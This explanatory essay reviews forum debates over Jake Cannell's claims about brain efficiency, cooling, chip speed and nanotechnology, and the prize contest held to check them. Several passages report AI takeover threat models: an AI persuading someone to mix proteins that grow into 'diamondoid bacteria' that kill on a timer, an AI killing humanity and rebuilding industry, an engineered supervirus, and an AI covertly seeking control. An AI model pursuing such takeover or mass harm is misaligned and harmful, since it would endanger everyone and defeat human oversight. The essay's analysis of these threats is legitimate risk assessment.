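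He wasn't highly confident that this would work, and was least sure that the gradient would steepen as the computer shrank. One reason for doubt is that heat also has to cross a layer of coolant at the surface, which wouldn't necessarily get thinner. If the gradient didn't steepen, he expected that halving the computer's width would at worst double the temperature difference.

In case a larger temperature difference was needed, he suggested a colder coolant. He cited an analysis that put the average temperature difference between brain and blood at no more than about 2.5 °C. Liquid nitrogen, at 77 kelvin, would allow a difference about 100 times larger with the computer still at body temperature.

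### Cannell's reply

Cannell's best answer was that Wentworth had left out the synapses. Packing the same synapses closer together shortens the wires between them but doesn't change the energy each synapse uses. In a brain a tenth as wide, the wiring would produce 10 times as much heat per unit of surface area, and the synapses 100 times as much.

He is right, and the radius R no longer cancels. At a fixed power P, the temperature difference due to conduction is proportional to P/R. If synapses used all the power, the hazelnut would be 25 °C hotter than its coolant instead of 2.5 °C. If the gradient also did not steepen, the difference would be 250 °C, which is about the limit for cooling with liquid nitrogen.

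He also argued that a given amount of coolant can absorb only so much heat, and that a computer's surface limits how much coolant can flow into it. Such a limit must exist, but 10 watts is far below it. Water that warms by 10 °C can remove 10 watts at a flow of a quarter of a millilitre per second. If channels took up a tenth of the hazelnut's cross-section, the water would only have to move at about 2 centimetres per second.

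Cannell's own figures for graphics chips also suggest that the hazelnut-sized computer could be cooled. He put the heat output of these chips, which engineers already cool, at close to a million watts per square metre in 2021. The computer, still using the full 10 watts, would give off about 20,000 watts per square metre, or 100,000 if we use his figure for the brain's surface.

Heat is a more serious problem for computers that use far more than 10 watts. Cannell pointed out that logic chips are flat largely because a flat shape has more surface for getting power in and heat out, though it makes the connections to memory longer. Memory is easier to stack in layers because it gives off less heat. He cited an estimate by Cavin and colleagues that chips at the end of Moore's Law might hold 100 times as many transistors as in 2021 but be only about three times as energy-efficient. A graphics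 chip built that way would need 10 kilowatts to run all its transistors at full speed. Stacking does save energy, as Wentworth's argument about shorter wires implies. A commenter cited a 2006 Intel article in which two stacked layers of logic matched the performance of a flat design with 46 percent of the power.

Cannell said that with the radiation formula he had meant the temperature a device would reach in a vacuum with no coolant. He promised to look further into Wentworth's formula, which he thought was probably wrong, but added that temperature and size were "not one of the more core claims" and that a correction would probably not change his conclusion much. Wentworth saw a pattern in this, because the missing qualifier made the claim true but useless for showing what would limit a superintelligence, which would presumably cool its computers.

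A third participant tried to defend the section by reading it as a claim about biology. On this reading, the brain could be smaller, but cooling it would take a lot of an animal's resources, so its size isn't evidence that it evolved inefficiently. Wentworth tentatively accepted this but replied that it had little bearing on AI, because a single constraint that applies to brains and not machines could be enough for machines to far outperform brains.

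Cooling is a doubtful explanation even for the size of the biological brain. About 750 millilitres of blood flow through the brain each minute, and 10 watts of heat warms that blood by only about 0.2 °C. The brain needs most of this blood for oxygen regardless of cooling. It seems at least as likely that the brain is as large as it is because its cells need space for their own upkeep.

### Does refrigeration beat the Landauer limit?

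Liquid nitrogen seems to offer a second advantage. The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so a computer at 30 kelvin could erase a bit with a tenth of the energy it would need at 300. But something has to move the heat from the cold computer to the warm world. Even a perfect refrigerator that removes heat Q at temperature T_c and releases it at T_h needs work of

W = Q(T_h − T_c)/T_c.

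For one erased bit, Q is kT_c ln 2. Adding the two gives

Q + W = kT_h ln 2,

which is the Landauer limit at the warmer temperature. Wentworth made the same calculation with round numbers. At a tenth of the temperature the computer uses a tenth of the power, and the refrigerator uses nine times that, so the total comes back to where it started. He and Cannell agreed on this. Real refrigerators need several times the ideal work, so in practice the total would be higher.

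Cooling can still help a machine that runs far above the limit, as today's chips do. The voltage a transistor needs is roughly proportional to temperature. At 77 kelvin, it could fall to about a quarter of its room-temperature value, and the energy needed to charge a wire, which depends on the voltage squared, could fall to a fifteenth. A perfect refrigerator would multiply the machine's total energy use by four, leaving a fourfold saving, but a real refrigerator would use up most of that saving. A machine in a naturally cold place wouldn't need refrigeration, but Cannell noted that no place on Earth is cold enough to gain an order of magnitude.

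### Why the brain is slow

Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second. Chips run at around a billion cycles per second, and their signals can travel at about half the speed of light. Brains are therefore about a million times slower by both measures. In both, the fastest signals travel roughly 10 centimetres per cycle.

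The brain's low voltage doesn't explain this. A transistor's top speed is roughly proportional to

(V − V_t)²/V,

where V is the supply voltage and V_t the threshold at which the transistor switches on. Cannell takes 1 volt and 0.5 volts for a chip, and 0.070 and 0.055 volts for the brain. On those numbers, a digital circuit at the brain's voltages would be about 80 times slower than a chip but still reach some 13 megahertz, thousands of times faster than a neuron.

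His explanation is energy. If each operation takes a fixed amount, a brain that runs a thousand times faster uses a thousand times the power. He applies this to an imaginary artificial brain with the same efficiency as the real one:

| Speed | Power | Time needed for a year of human thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilohertz (the brain) | 10 watts | 1 year |
| 1 megahertz | 10 kilowatts | 9 hours |
| 1 gigahertz | 10 megawatts | 32 seconds |

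The year of thought takes about 88 kilowatt-hours in every row, so a faster computer needs more power and is harder to cool, but uses no more energy per thought. A machine connected to the electricity grid can draw 10 kilowatts, which is more than an animal could get from the food it finds.

Cannell also objected to high speeds because of heat. He wrote that a gigahertz brain would be hotter than the surface of the sun, and after Wentworth's criticism he suggested adding the word "uncooled". By his comparison, the megahertz brain would give off about as much heat per square metre as a graphics chip, though heat is harder to remove from the middle of a solid object than from a flat one.

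A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* had already calculated that water moving at 100 metres per second through branching pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres would carry away 400 megawatts if it warmed from 0 to 100 °C. The pipes would take up most of the brain's cross-section, and the pumps alone would need megawatts. But the gigahertz brain's 10 megawatts would require only a fortieth of that flow, or about 2.4 metres per second through the same pipes. Such a system would still be difficult to build, and the calculation leaves out how the heat gets from the circuits to the water, but it shows that Cannell's comparison with the sun doesn't establish a physical limit.

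### Speed or memory

With a fixed amount of power, a neural network can run faster only if it has fewer weights, because it must read its weights to use them and each reading takes energy. Suppose 10 watts is enough for 10¹⁴ readings a second, Cannell's lower estimate for the brain. The machine can have 2 × 10¹⁴ weights and read each one every two seconds, as the brain does. If it instead reads each weight a billion times a second, it can have only 100,000 weights, about enough to recognise handwritten digits.

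Cannell thinks the large, slow machine is much better, because a learner has to store what it has learned. He estimates that a person takes in about 10¹⁵ bits through the senses over a lifetime, after compression, and that the brain's synapses can store about the same amount. He calls this "probably not a coincidence". The match is weak evidence, since both figures are rough and the first depends heavily on the assumed compression. He also points out that primates, elephants and whales separately evolved very large brains along with lives of 40 years or more, which is better evidence that memory is valuable to a long-lived animal.

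The same trade-off explains why a fast chip doesn't automatically give a fast mind. Cannell estimated that a single 2021 GPU could do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. Holding the weights would take about 1,000 GPUs. Together they could run about 1,000 copies of the mind at roughly human speed, but they could not run one copy 1,000 times faster.

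The reason is the time it takes to fetch numbers from memory, as Ege Erdil explained to other readers of the prize thread. A GPU can do roughly 1,000 calculations in the time it takes to fetch one number, so if it uses each weight only once before fetching the next, it spends nearly all its time waiting. It works at full capacity only when many copies of a model, or many pieces of text, use the same weight at once. Cannell told a reader who expected larger energy budgets to bring faster thinking that GPUs are "amazing at simulating insect brains at high speeds". He expected neuromorphic hardware to avoid the delay because it stores weights where it uses them, and he gave an example of such a machine running minds at 100 times human speed.

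### "At the same clock rate"

The speed section of *Brain Efficiency* puzzlingly concludes that even a superintelligence on non-exotic hardware could not think much faster than an artificial brain on "equivalent hardware at the same clock rate". Wentworth replied that this wording rules out any difference in hardware speed, because it assumes that both machines have the same hardware and clock rate. Another critic, the user DirectedEvolution, accepted Cannell's trade-offs between speed and memory for the sake of argument but still objected that the conclusion depended on the words "equivalent hardware". Yudkowsky was concerned about an AI whose hardware could grow in ways a brain can't.

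Cannell answered that, in context, the sentence meant that the brain gets an unusual amount done in each cycle. People can recognise an object in a tenth of a second to a second, and each step from one group of neurons to the next takes about 10 milliseconds, so the whole task takes a dozen to a hundred steps. He thought no machine could do it in far fewer, so a very fast mind would have to be like the brain in using few steps. He agreed that digital minds "can think much faster".

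Read this way, the sentence is a claim about algorithms, and it fits object recognition best. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* doubted that it would hold for planning or reasoning. A slow brain has to favour methods with few steps, even if they waste memory, but a fast machine doesn't. For example, a computer needs an enormous table of stored answers to calculate a sine in two clock cycles, but with 200 cycles it can work out the answer without a table. The commenter imagined an AI with a large parallel processor and a small, fast serial one beside it. Cannell replied that designs with many simple processors close to their memory usually save energy, because moving data takes a lot of it. That is a good reason to build most of the machine that way, but it doesn't rule out adding the small serial processor.

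By the time of the prize thread, Cannell had dropped the confusing qualifier from his position. He argued that ten watts can run a small network fast or a large one slowly, and that the large, slow one suits biology better, but that digital minds "obviously can spend the energy cost to run at fantastic speeds". He said that training GPT-4, for example, was possible only because its network ran about 10,000 times faster than a brain. Much of that speed comes from processing many passages at once, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4 could follow a single line of thought 10,000 times faster than a person.

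In a later forum thread, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, commenters discussed how much a single mind could be sped up. One argued that hardware made with 2024 manufacturing methods could run AI models up to about a million times faster, though "it just won't be cheap". Another doubted this because signals take longer to cross a larger chip and each layer of a network can't start until the previous layer has finished.

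## Could nanotechnology do better than living cells?

An AI could not get far better hardware within weeks from chip factories, because they take years to build and equip. In Yudkowsky's scenario, it uses nanotechnology instead. Cannell answers that living cells are already self-copying nanomachines that waste very little energy.

### What the machines would be for

Eric Drexler made the idea famous with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. According to Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World*, the book imagined tiny robots called assemblers, which would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right place and build whatever people programmed them to build, including more assemblers. Drexler's followers later turned to a factory made of such parts. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research project that grew out of this work, describes one that would fit on a desk, take in electricity and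 a simple gas such as propane or acetylene, and make products from diamond-like material.

Many people know the idea through "grey goo", the fear that assemblers might escape and consume the planet. Drexler has called these scenarios fantasies that grew out of a few quite different statements in his first book, and wrote that even those statements were obsolete a few years later.

Yudkowsky's scenario needs nanomachines partly as a weapon. In his essay *AGI Ruin*, an AI bribes or persuades someone to mix proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a crude factory, which builds better machines called "diamondoid bacteria". These multiply using sunlight and the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. They spread on the jet stream, hide in people's blood and strike on a timer. He offers this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do.

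The scenario also requires nanomachines to make computers. In the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell supposed that matching one person takes 10 GPUs and 10 kilowatts, and that overpowering humanity takes as much thinking as 10 billion people do. The AI would then need 100 billion GPUs and 100 terawatts, at least twenty times his estimate of the world's power production. If nanotechnology made computers a million times better, the equivalent of 100,000 GPUs and a 100-megawatt power station would be enough. Cannell wrote that he would agree more with Yudkowsky if such computers were feasible.

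In *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, GiveWell likewise expects that the technology would make computing radically cheaper and let a very small industrial base produce new weapons quickly.

### The energy needed to copy DNA

Cannell claims that cells use close to the least possible energy to copy DNA and to rearrange matter generally. He wrote that no superintelligence would significantly improve on cells "unless/until they can rewrite the laws of physics".

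In an exchange with a biomedical engineering student, he explained why the Landauer limit applies to copying. A cell that builds a strand of DNA takes loose molecules that could have ended up in any order and fixes them in one order. This erases information from the surroundings, just as writing to a memory erases what it held.

"Strong" nanotechnology would consist of artificial cells that do everything real cells do, but much faster and with orders of magnitude less energy. Cannell argued that if real cells are Pareto-efficient, only "weak" nanotechnology is possible, which he considered just another name for bioengineering.

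Readers can check the figure for DNA. Each position in a strand holds one of four bases, so writing it fixes two bits, and the limit at body temperature is

2kT ln 2 = 0.037 electronvolts.

A new base arrives with three phosphate groups and loses two of them when it joins the strand. Replacing them takes the energy of two ATP molecules, about 1 electronvolt. Copying therefore uses about 27 times the Landauer limit. The student had made a similar objection, pointing out that even one ATP supplies almost 30 times the limit for a single bit.

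Cannell suspected that the student was confusing the limits for reliable and unreliable bits. The copying enzyme does look nearly perfect by Cannell's own formula. It makes about one error in ten million bases before the cell's repair systems correct most of them, and exp(−E/kT) reaches that error rate at 0.43 electronvolts per bit, or 0.86 per base. But DaemonicSigil's work on erasure showed that this formula gives the energy that protects a bit from noise, and that a machine need not lose all of it as heat. Accuracy still requires some energy. *Copying Life*, from the Center for Systems Biology Dresden, describes a simple model in which copying becomes accurate only when the energy used passes a threshold.

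Cannell is broadly right about DNA, because a factor of 27 is small in an argument about factors of a million. The student ended up close to his view, and was about 75 percent confident that nobody could copy DNA into RNA with substantially less energy. But attaching the bases takes well under 1 percent of the energy that a bacterium uses to reproduce, so a cell could copy its DNA with perfect efficiency and still waste most of its energy.

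### The energy needed to copy a cell

For whole cells, another participant cited Jeremy England's *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013), which derives a minimum for the heat an organism gives off when it reproduces. The less likely two bacteria are to turn back into one bacterium and its food, the more heat the division must release. For *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, England calculated a minimum of 42 kT for every link between amino acids in its proteins. The real bacterium gives off about 220 kT per link, just over five times the minimum. England found it remarkable that an organism that also has to cope with many different environments came this close.

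In this theory, the minimum heat a replicator gives off per copy rises with its durability, which is a problem for hopes of building better replicators from diamond. MIT News reports that the theory may favour RNA over DNA because RNA can grow faster. RNA is also much less durable. By the same reasoning, a diamond machine would have to give off more heat per copy than a protein one simply because it lasts longer.

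The theory may not support such comparisons. Artemy Kolchinsky's *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024) argues from basic principles that England's result should not be read as a universal law linking heat to growth and decay. The second law relates the heat from a process to the chance of the same process running in reverse. Dead cells usually fall apart by other routes, so slow decay doesn't show that making something had to release much heat. The ratio of five is therefore weaker evidence than Cannell took it to be.

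Cannell also relied on a calculation that counts the bits needed to specify where a bacterium's atoms go. One commenter called the result absurd, because a bacterium only has to produce a working daughter cell, and most of its atoms don't need exact positions. Cannell agreed that the count was too high, but only by one or a few orders of magnitude. He thought the heat the cell gives off implied a true figure of 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ bits. This reasoning is circular, because a bit count derived from the heat will match the heat however wasteful the cell is. By comparison, the bacterium's DNA holds only about 9 million bits.

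### Weak bonds and blind evolution

Yudkowsky challenged Cannell over synapses in the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. His case for nanotechnology appears elsewhere and is mostly about strength and power, which Cannell's claim doesn't cover.

Yudkowsky set out his argument most fully in an exchange with titotal, a computational physicist who had criticised his chemistry. Diamond and flesh both contain strong bonds between carbon atoms, yet a diamond blade cuts flesh. His explanation is that a structure fails at its weakest points. Weak forces, which he compares to static cling, hold a protein's long chain in its folded shape. He argues that a machine with strong bonds throughout could tear open a cell membrane or a white blood cell, and he expects molecular machines to deliver much more power for their size than biology does.

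Anyone who thinks such machines are possible has to explain why evolution hasn't produced them. Yudkowsky argues that evolution can reach a design only through a series of small mutations, each of which helps by itself. A wheel and a bearing, for example, are useless without each other. He knew of only three cases in which a freely rotating wheel had evolved, and one of these is part of ATP synthase. Weak bonds also suit this step-by-step process, because a small change to a loosely folded protein often gives another protein that works. An engineer can change many parts at once and so reach designs that evolution can't.

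Yudkowsky had contrasted the same enzyme with the brain and attributed the enzyme's efficiency to its age and importance. The machinery that copies DNA is even older and at least as important, so by his reasoning it should be efficient too. He and Cannell therefore have little to disagree about on this narrow point.

The critic titotal objected that Yudkowsky's phrase "static cling" is misleading. Covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, hold a protein's chain together, and some proteins, such as the keratin in horn, also have covalent links between their folds. Covalent bonds typically take hundreds of kilojoules per mole to break, compared with about 10 for the hydrogen bonds that cause much of the folding and 4 or less for the weakest forces. A protein engineer in the discussion nevertheless thought Yudkowsky's analogy was good. The engineer thought a protein that relied on covalent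 bonds for its shape would probably work over a much wider range of temperatures and in many more liquids.

"Strong" also has several meanings. In *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, bhauth distinguishes resistance to stretching, crushing and impact, and notes that a large diamond resists impact less well than some protein materials. Weak bonds are also useful, since an enzyme must change shape to bind and release its target, which requires some bonds that break easily. Yudkowsky is right that diamond can do things flesh can't, but flesh can also do things that diamond can't.

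### Does an efficient cell rule out a better machine?

Even if cells used the least possible energy for everything they do, a machine could match that efficiency and surpass them in other ways. The forum user Vaniver had made this point to Cannell, arguing that a bird may use less energy per mile than a jet, but the jet flies faster and carries more people. Another reader remarked that biology can produce very fast animals with very good legs, but no rocket cars.

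Cannell's own concept allows for this, because a Pareto-efficient cell can still have a rival that gives up some abilities to gain others. A jet is worse than a bird at feeding and repairing itself, for example, but is still worth building. In the exchange with the student, Cannell compared cells with generations of chip factories, where a newer process is better than an older one at nearly everything. But an AI would only need machines that were better at the few things it wanted, as the student also told him.

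Even the comparisons that Cannell cites depend on the choice of measure. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* gives an efficiency of 47.6 percent for the best research solar cells and 46.8 percent for algae in one experiment. It also gives about 20 percent for ordinary solar panels and 28 percent for chlorophyll, but the chlorophyll figure counts only the short-lived chemicals a plant makes before it makes sugar. Most crops store 1 or 2 percent of the sunlight that reaches them, around a tenth of what an ordinary panel turns into electricity.

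The inference from cells to computers is weaker still. Cannell writes that nanotechnology is "fundamentally robotic", so the energy needed to rearrange matter limits what it can do. But the matter in a computer only has to be rearranged once, when someone builds it. Turning carbon dioxide into a kilogram of diamond takes at least 33 million joules. If a factory needed ten times that to build a one-kilogram computer, building it would take about as much energy as running it for a year at the brain's 10 watts. The energy the computer uses while running depends on its switches and wires, not on how efficiently cells copy DNA. With precise enough tools, engineers might even be able to build some of the low-voltage switches that Byrnes described and that they have not yet got to work.

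Energy doesn't seem to limit the weapon either. A milligram of diamond for each of 8 billion people comes to 8 tonnes. Making it would take at least 260 billion joules, which a one-gigawatt power station produces in under five minutes. If the process were a hundred times less efficient, the station would need about seven hours.

Mikola Lysenko argued that energy limits would at least prevent grey goo. Lysenko assumed 10²⁰ moles of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, 390 kilojoules to turn each mole into diamond, and 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and concluded that converting even 1 percent of the carbon dioxide would take thousands of years. Those numbers give about 12 years to convert all of it. The atmosphere also holds over a thousand times less carbon dioxide than Lysenko assumed, which cuts the time to a little over three days. Nobody could capture all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, but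 with 1 percent of it, the conversion would still take less than a year.

Replicators could grow alarmingly fast even if they copied themselves no better than cells do. Drexler's 1986 book imagined one that would copy itself in about 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium can at its best. With unlimited supplies, one such machine and its copies would weigh a million tonnes after about a day. Real bacteria don't do this, because they run out of food and other organisms eat them. In *grey goo is unlikely* (2023), bhauth points out that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of bacteria and algae, and that a nanobot made largely of something rare would have the same problem.

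If nanotechnology could build factories in weeks, more efficient computers would hardly matter, because, as habryka told Cannell, the AI could just build many GPUs. Cannell has to reply that nanotechnology can't make chips quickly either, and that it could realistically offer only his warehouse of slow-learning brains in vats. Byrnes thought that even those could be dangerous. An AI could grow them far larger than a skull allows, cool them with liquid at 1 °C and connect them by radio to robot bodies. They would be no use for a takeover within days. But an AI that had already killed everyone could spend decades rebuilding industry with them, so it would not have to keep people alive to run chip factories.

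### Trying to build with diamond

Diamond nanomachines may be impossible to build, which is a better reason for doubt than thermodynamics. titotal's *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023) follows the Nanofactory Collaboration's attempt to build them. The group's leading figures were Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, whose estimates of the brain's energy use Cannell also cites. The group planned to position atoms mechanically on a diamond surface, then build complex structures, then run many tools in parallel. It expected to finish these steps by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

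One of their papers simulated the very simple task of placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond and withdrawing the tool. A tool at this scale can't just let go, because it is bonded to its cargo. Once the cargo bonds to the surface, the tool has to break its own bond. Titotal's account compares this to a bricklayer who glues a hand to each brick, glues the brick to the wall and tears the hand free.

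In the simulation, lowering the tool released about 3 electronvolts, and withdrawing it required overcoming a barrier of about 5 electronvolts. The carbon often came away with the tool because that took less energy than leaving it behind. A tool tipped with germanium failed four times out of five, and one tipped with silicon failed every time. Two tools could also fuse if they touched. In a later paper, the group reported that the germanium tool worked every time in a better simulation, which titotal found hard to believe.

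Almost everyone in the project worked on theory. Its one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, started on diamond in 2008 and gave up after ten months with only a few blurred images. The team used a microscope that scans a surface with a very fine tip. Pressing a damaged tip into silicon restores it, but diamond is too hard for that, so the researchers had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. After turning to silicon, they managed to flip a tiny mechanical switch on its surface. In 2023, titotal could find hardly any work from after 2013 on building with diamond in this way.

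The project was small and short of money, so its failure shows that the work is hard but not that it is impossible. The project also tested only one route. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI starts with proteins, which cells already make to order, and uses them to build the next generation of tools. By then he had switched from saying "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded", partly because critics kept pointing out that nobody knows how to assemble diamond mechanically.

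Some of bhauth's objections also apply to the protein route. Enzymes need weak bonds to move, and heat breaks those bonds. Some organisms grow at 100 °C, but bhauth considers 200 °C impossible. This limits enzymes to reactions that organic molecules can carry out at fairly low temperatures, and bhauth thinks life already performs nearly all the useful ones. A nanobot couldn't melt its materials, as many 3D printers do, because heat spreads too quickly across such small distances. An organic chemist who commented on titotal's work added that repair would be a problem, because a broken diamond part would have to be taken apart atom by atom, whereas a cell can break a damaged protein into amino acids and reuse them.

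How much a very intelligent AI could speed this up depends on how much it could work out without experiments. One commenter who knew about simulation wrote that the most trustworthy methods for simulating chemical reactions need computing that grows with the seventh power of the system's size, so doubling the size takes 128 times as much. Faster methods often have errors larger than the energy differences that decide whether a reaction works. The same commenter thought AI could help a lot with designing larger, stiffer parts, where simpler methods are good enough. The limits on simulating reactions suggest that an AI would have to learn the chemistry in a laboratory, at the speed of its experiments. This makes nanotechnology within days much less likely, but is less reassuring over a period of years.

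### Engineered viruses

An AI might not need nanotechnology to kill people, because it could use biological weapons. Cannell accepted that an AI could kill much of humanity with an engineered "supervirus", but considered this outside the scenario he was disputing. He mentioned it only because people raised it whenever he argued against nanotechnology. He expected it to be very difficult to wipe out humanity this way, and to get harder each year as ordinary AI improved. His main reason was again that biology is so efficient.

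He also doubted that an AI would want to. He thought people would remain useful to the economy as efficient general-purpose robots even after AIs had taken most of the well-paid intellectual work, so a power-hungry AI would do better to seek control covertly. One reader replied that this was not very reassuring, and that an AI intent on destruction might not care about the economy.

The same reader objected that viruses evolve to spread, which often means keeping their hosts alive. The absence of a natural virus that kills nearly everyone is therefore weak evidence of what a designer could make. The myxoma virus, which Australia released against rabbits in 1950, at first killed more than 99 percent of those it infected. The rabbits survived as a species because some resisted the virus and milder strains soon took over. This gives some support to Cannell's view that extinction by virus is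 difficult, but the rabbits survived for reasons unrelated to how efficiently cells use energy.

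## How did the forum judge the physics?

Few readers of LessWrong could check a calculation about electrons in a copper wire. Gietelink Oldenziel set out to get Cannell's calculations checked and would judge the prize entries himself. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, he wrote that the analysis had impressed him ever since it came out, but that he could not tell whether it was correct.

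### What the prize rewarded

Gietelink Oldenziel offered $250 for a spot check or thorough review of any technical claim in *Brain Efficiency* or in Cannell's other posts and comments. His examples included losses in wires, the Landauer limit, cooling, the brain's working memory and the end of Moore's Law. Readers could also argue about doom, but he would ignore those arguments when awarding the prize. Cannell matched the $250, and another reader offered $75.

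Gietelink Oldenziel announced that he would reward entries for "pushing the depth of the debate tree", which meant taking the argument further than anyone had before. He would not judge who was right, so a mistaken entry that drew out a better answer could beat a correct one that repeated a familiar objection.

His first judgement went against DaemonicSigil. In a footnote to the announcement, he called *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, then two days old, a step in the right direction. After reading Cannell's response, though, he thought DaemonicSigil had not seriously engaged with the technical material and had retreated to the much weaker claim that exotic reversible computers might beat the limits. But DaemonicSigil also thought Cannell's figure for the energy needed to erase a bit was about 50 times too high, which matters for any machine that erases bits.

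DaemonicSigil told the thread that the mathematics still needed checking, and Gietelink Oldenziel asked how long that would take, so that the work could be entered for the prize. DaemonicSigil guessed a 75 percent chance of finishing by 8 May. The finished work, which included a simulation of bit erasure, won a share of the prize money.

Byrnes, who had stayed out of the argument, began his first comment by saying that he certainly didn't expect a prize for it. Gietelink Oldenziel encouraged him to share what he knew about wires, and Byrnes gave in.

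### The awards

The contest attracted more than a hundred comments. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Gietelink Oldenziel gave $150 each to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Erdil. He, Cannell and Eli Tyre contributed the $600.

He praised Byrnes for his knowledge, patience and open-mindedness, and DaemonicSigil for extensive calculations. He cited four comments by spxtr and reprinted the one that works out the heat lost in a coaxial cable. Erdil won for pressing both sides to say exactly where they disagreed, and for being the first to suggest testing Cannell's figure on a cable. Erdil had expected the figure to hold up. He agreed with spxtr that the tile model was "unphysical and very strange", but thought that anyone who tried to beat Cannell's figure by many orders of magnitude would run into some problem.

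The awards don't reliably show which of Cannell's claims failed. Gietelink Oldenziel singled out work on bits and wires. Wentworth won nothing for his objection on cooling, although cooling was an eligible topic and Gietelink Oldenziel had even told a reader who summarised that dispute that such efforts would probably earn a share. No one who had questioned the synapse estimate won anything either.

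He called his assessment a layman's, and described how his own opinion had changed rather than ruling on each claim. He had been sympathetic enough to Cannell's ideas to give a talk on them, but was now "much more skeptical". He had not realised how far Cannell's views differed from those of academic physicists. He thought the tile model was "likely invalid", and that Cannell should at least set out its claims in more detail and submit them to peer review. He still found many of Cannell's points about the design trade-offs in brains and computers sensible and important.

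### What Cannell changed

Cannell made few visible corrections to *Brain Efficiency*. In a June 2023 reply to Byrnes, he quoted his sentence about "the fundamental (nano) wire energy" and regretted the word "fundamental". The sentence now has "fundamental baseline irreversible (nano) wire energy", so he seems to have kept the word and added a qualification.

He had also told Wentworth that he would look into the cooling argument and add a note linking to Wentworth's comment if he thought a correction was justified. The post has no such note. It still describes the gigahertz brain as much hotter than the sun's surface, without the word "uncooled" that he had suggested adding.

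After a commenter on Cannell's original post argued that a fast machine could use methods with many steps in sequence, Cannell agreed that he should have discussed this in more detail and rewrote part of the section on circuits. He probably left the rest of the post unchanged because he still believed it.

### Credentials

Readers who couldn't follow the physics could consider who was making the argument. One participant, a self-described physicist working in nanoelectronics, recommended giving Byrnes the whole $250. In a long footnote to *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Byrnes listed his credentials and told anyone able to judge the physics to ignore the footnote. He had a doctorate in physics, had taken courses in semiconductors and thermodynamics, held a patent on a rather odd transistor, and had read to the end a textbook on transistor noise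 that he called "excruciatingly boring".

Byrnes was passing on Yablonovitch's account of wires, and his better argument was that far more experts had examined Yablonovitch's ideas than examine an ordinary peer-reviewed paper. Yablonovitch had helped to invent photonic bandgaps, a way of making materials that block certain colours of light, and a limit on how well solar cells can trap light is named after him. Byrnes thought it possible but unlikely that the National Science Foundation had spent $50 million on projects that basic physics rules out.

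More than a year before the contest, two physicists told Cannell in comments on the original post that his wire model looked wrong. But the participants' known qualifications were mostly in physics and electronics, so their views are better evidence about wires than about synapses. Cannell claimed to know more about synapses, telling one critic that they probably hadn't done the "many thousands of hours" of reading the subject needed. A chip engineer similarly questioned Yudkowsky's expertise, saying that as far as they could find, he had never built anything in engineering. One of Cannell's employees, after disclosing the connection, supported him on the brain's energy efficiency but disagreed with him about whether an AI could rapidly improve its own software.

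### When a model fits the data

Cannell thought the strongest evidence for his model was that it kept giving the right numbers. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, he wrote that its successful predictions "more or less" proved it correct "in a bayesian sense". In Bayesian reasoning, a successful prediction favours a theory only to the extent that rival theories predicted the result less well. The capacitor formula that Byrnes used fits the wires on real chips about equally well, so measurements of those wires can't distinguish the two. Erdil's suggestion was so useful because distinguishing them required a wire for which they gave very different answers, such as a long cable or a chip wire at low voltage.

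The two men also wanted different kinds of evidence. Cannell asked for a measurement, while Byrnes wanted Cannell to derive the supposed build-up of noise from the standard formulas in an electronics textbook. Byrnes pointed out that these formulas rest on deep principles too, since the formula for thermal noise in a wire is a one-dimensional version of Planck's law for radiation from a hot object. In his account, each kept using his own model to show that the other couldn't possibly be right, and they went "around and around".

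One reader with a background in cognitive neuroscience thought that the match with the data was Cannell's best point and that critics could dismiss it only if someone explained the coincidence with simpler assumptions. Another commenter found both sides "strangely overconfident" and wanted to see experiments.

### Sanity checks

Yudkowsky had based his argument on the thousands of ions that cells pump for every spike, and had not checked Cannell's numbers. A physicist in the thread thought this argument was enough, because you can know that a perpetual motion machine won't work without finding the faulty part.

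Comparing a highly efficient brain to a perpetual motion machine is too strong, because only the machine would break a law of physics. Another commenter objected, more subtly, that a sanity check should look for a false implication of the argument. If someone checks only whether the conclusion sounds absurd, no argument could ever persuade them. Yudkowsky's complaint about GPUs was the first kind of check, but it rested on a misreading.

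spxtr had a stronger check for wires. If they lost extra heat because of Landauer's principle, engineers would have noticed long ago. Cannell replied that he wasn't proposing any extra heat or any new physics, and that his model was consistent with the known equations for wires. But in that case the two should agree at every voltage, and they don't.

One commenter, who had looked into the subject years earlier and remembered that brains were close to maximum efficiency, at first thought Yudkowsky's figure was wrong. After briefly trying to redo the calculation, the commenter became less certain, deciding that a millionfold improvement was plausible on some estimates of how much the brain computes but not on others.

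### Two people withdraw

spxtr argued to Cannell several times that heat from electrical resistance has nothing to do with Landauer's limit, since a steady current heats a wire without carrying any information. Cannell answered that he had never modelled a steady current. spxtr threatened to leave if Cannell ignored the argument again. Cannell replied that he felt no obligation to respond to someone who would not acknowledge his model's correct predictions. spxtr then called the model "a crackpot theory" and withdrew.

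Gietelink Oldenziel reminded spxtr that winning the argument didn't require convincing Cannell. spxtr was willing to go on discussing the physics with other people. One of them strongly disapproved of spxtr's attitude and complained that calling the model unphysical didn't explain what was wrong with it. The complaint was fair at that point. spxtr supplied the missing explanation with the cable calculation, in a reply to Erdil. A commenter remarked that most of the quarrel would have been unnecessary if the calculation had come first.

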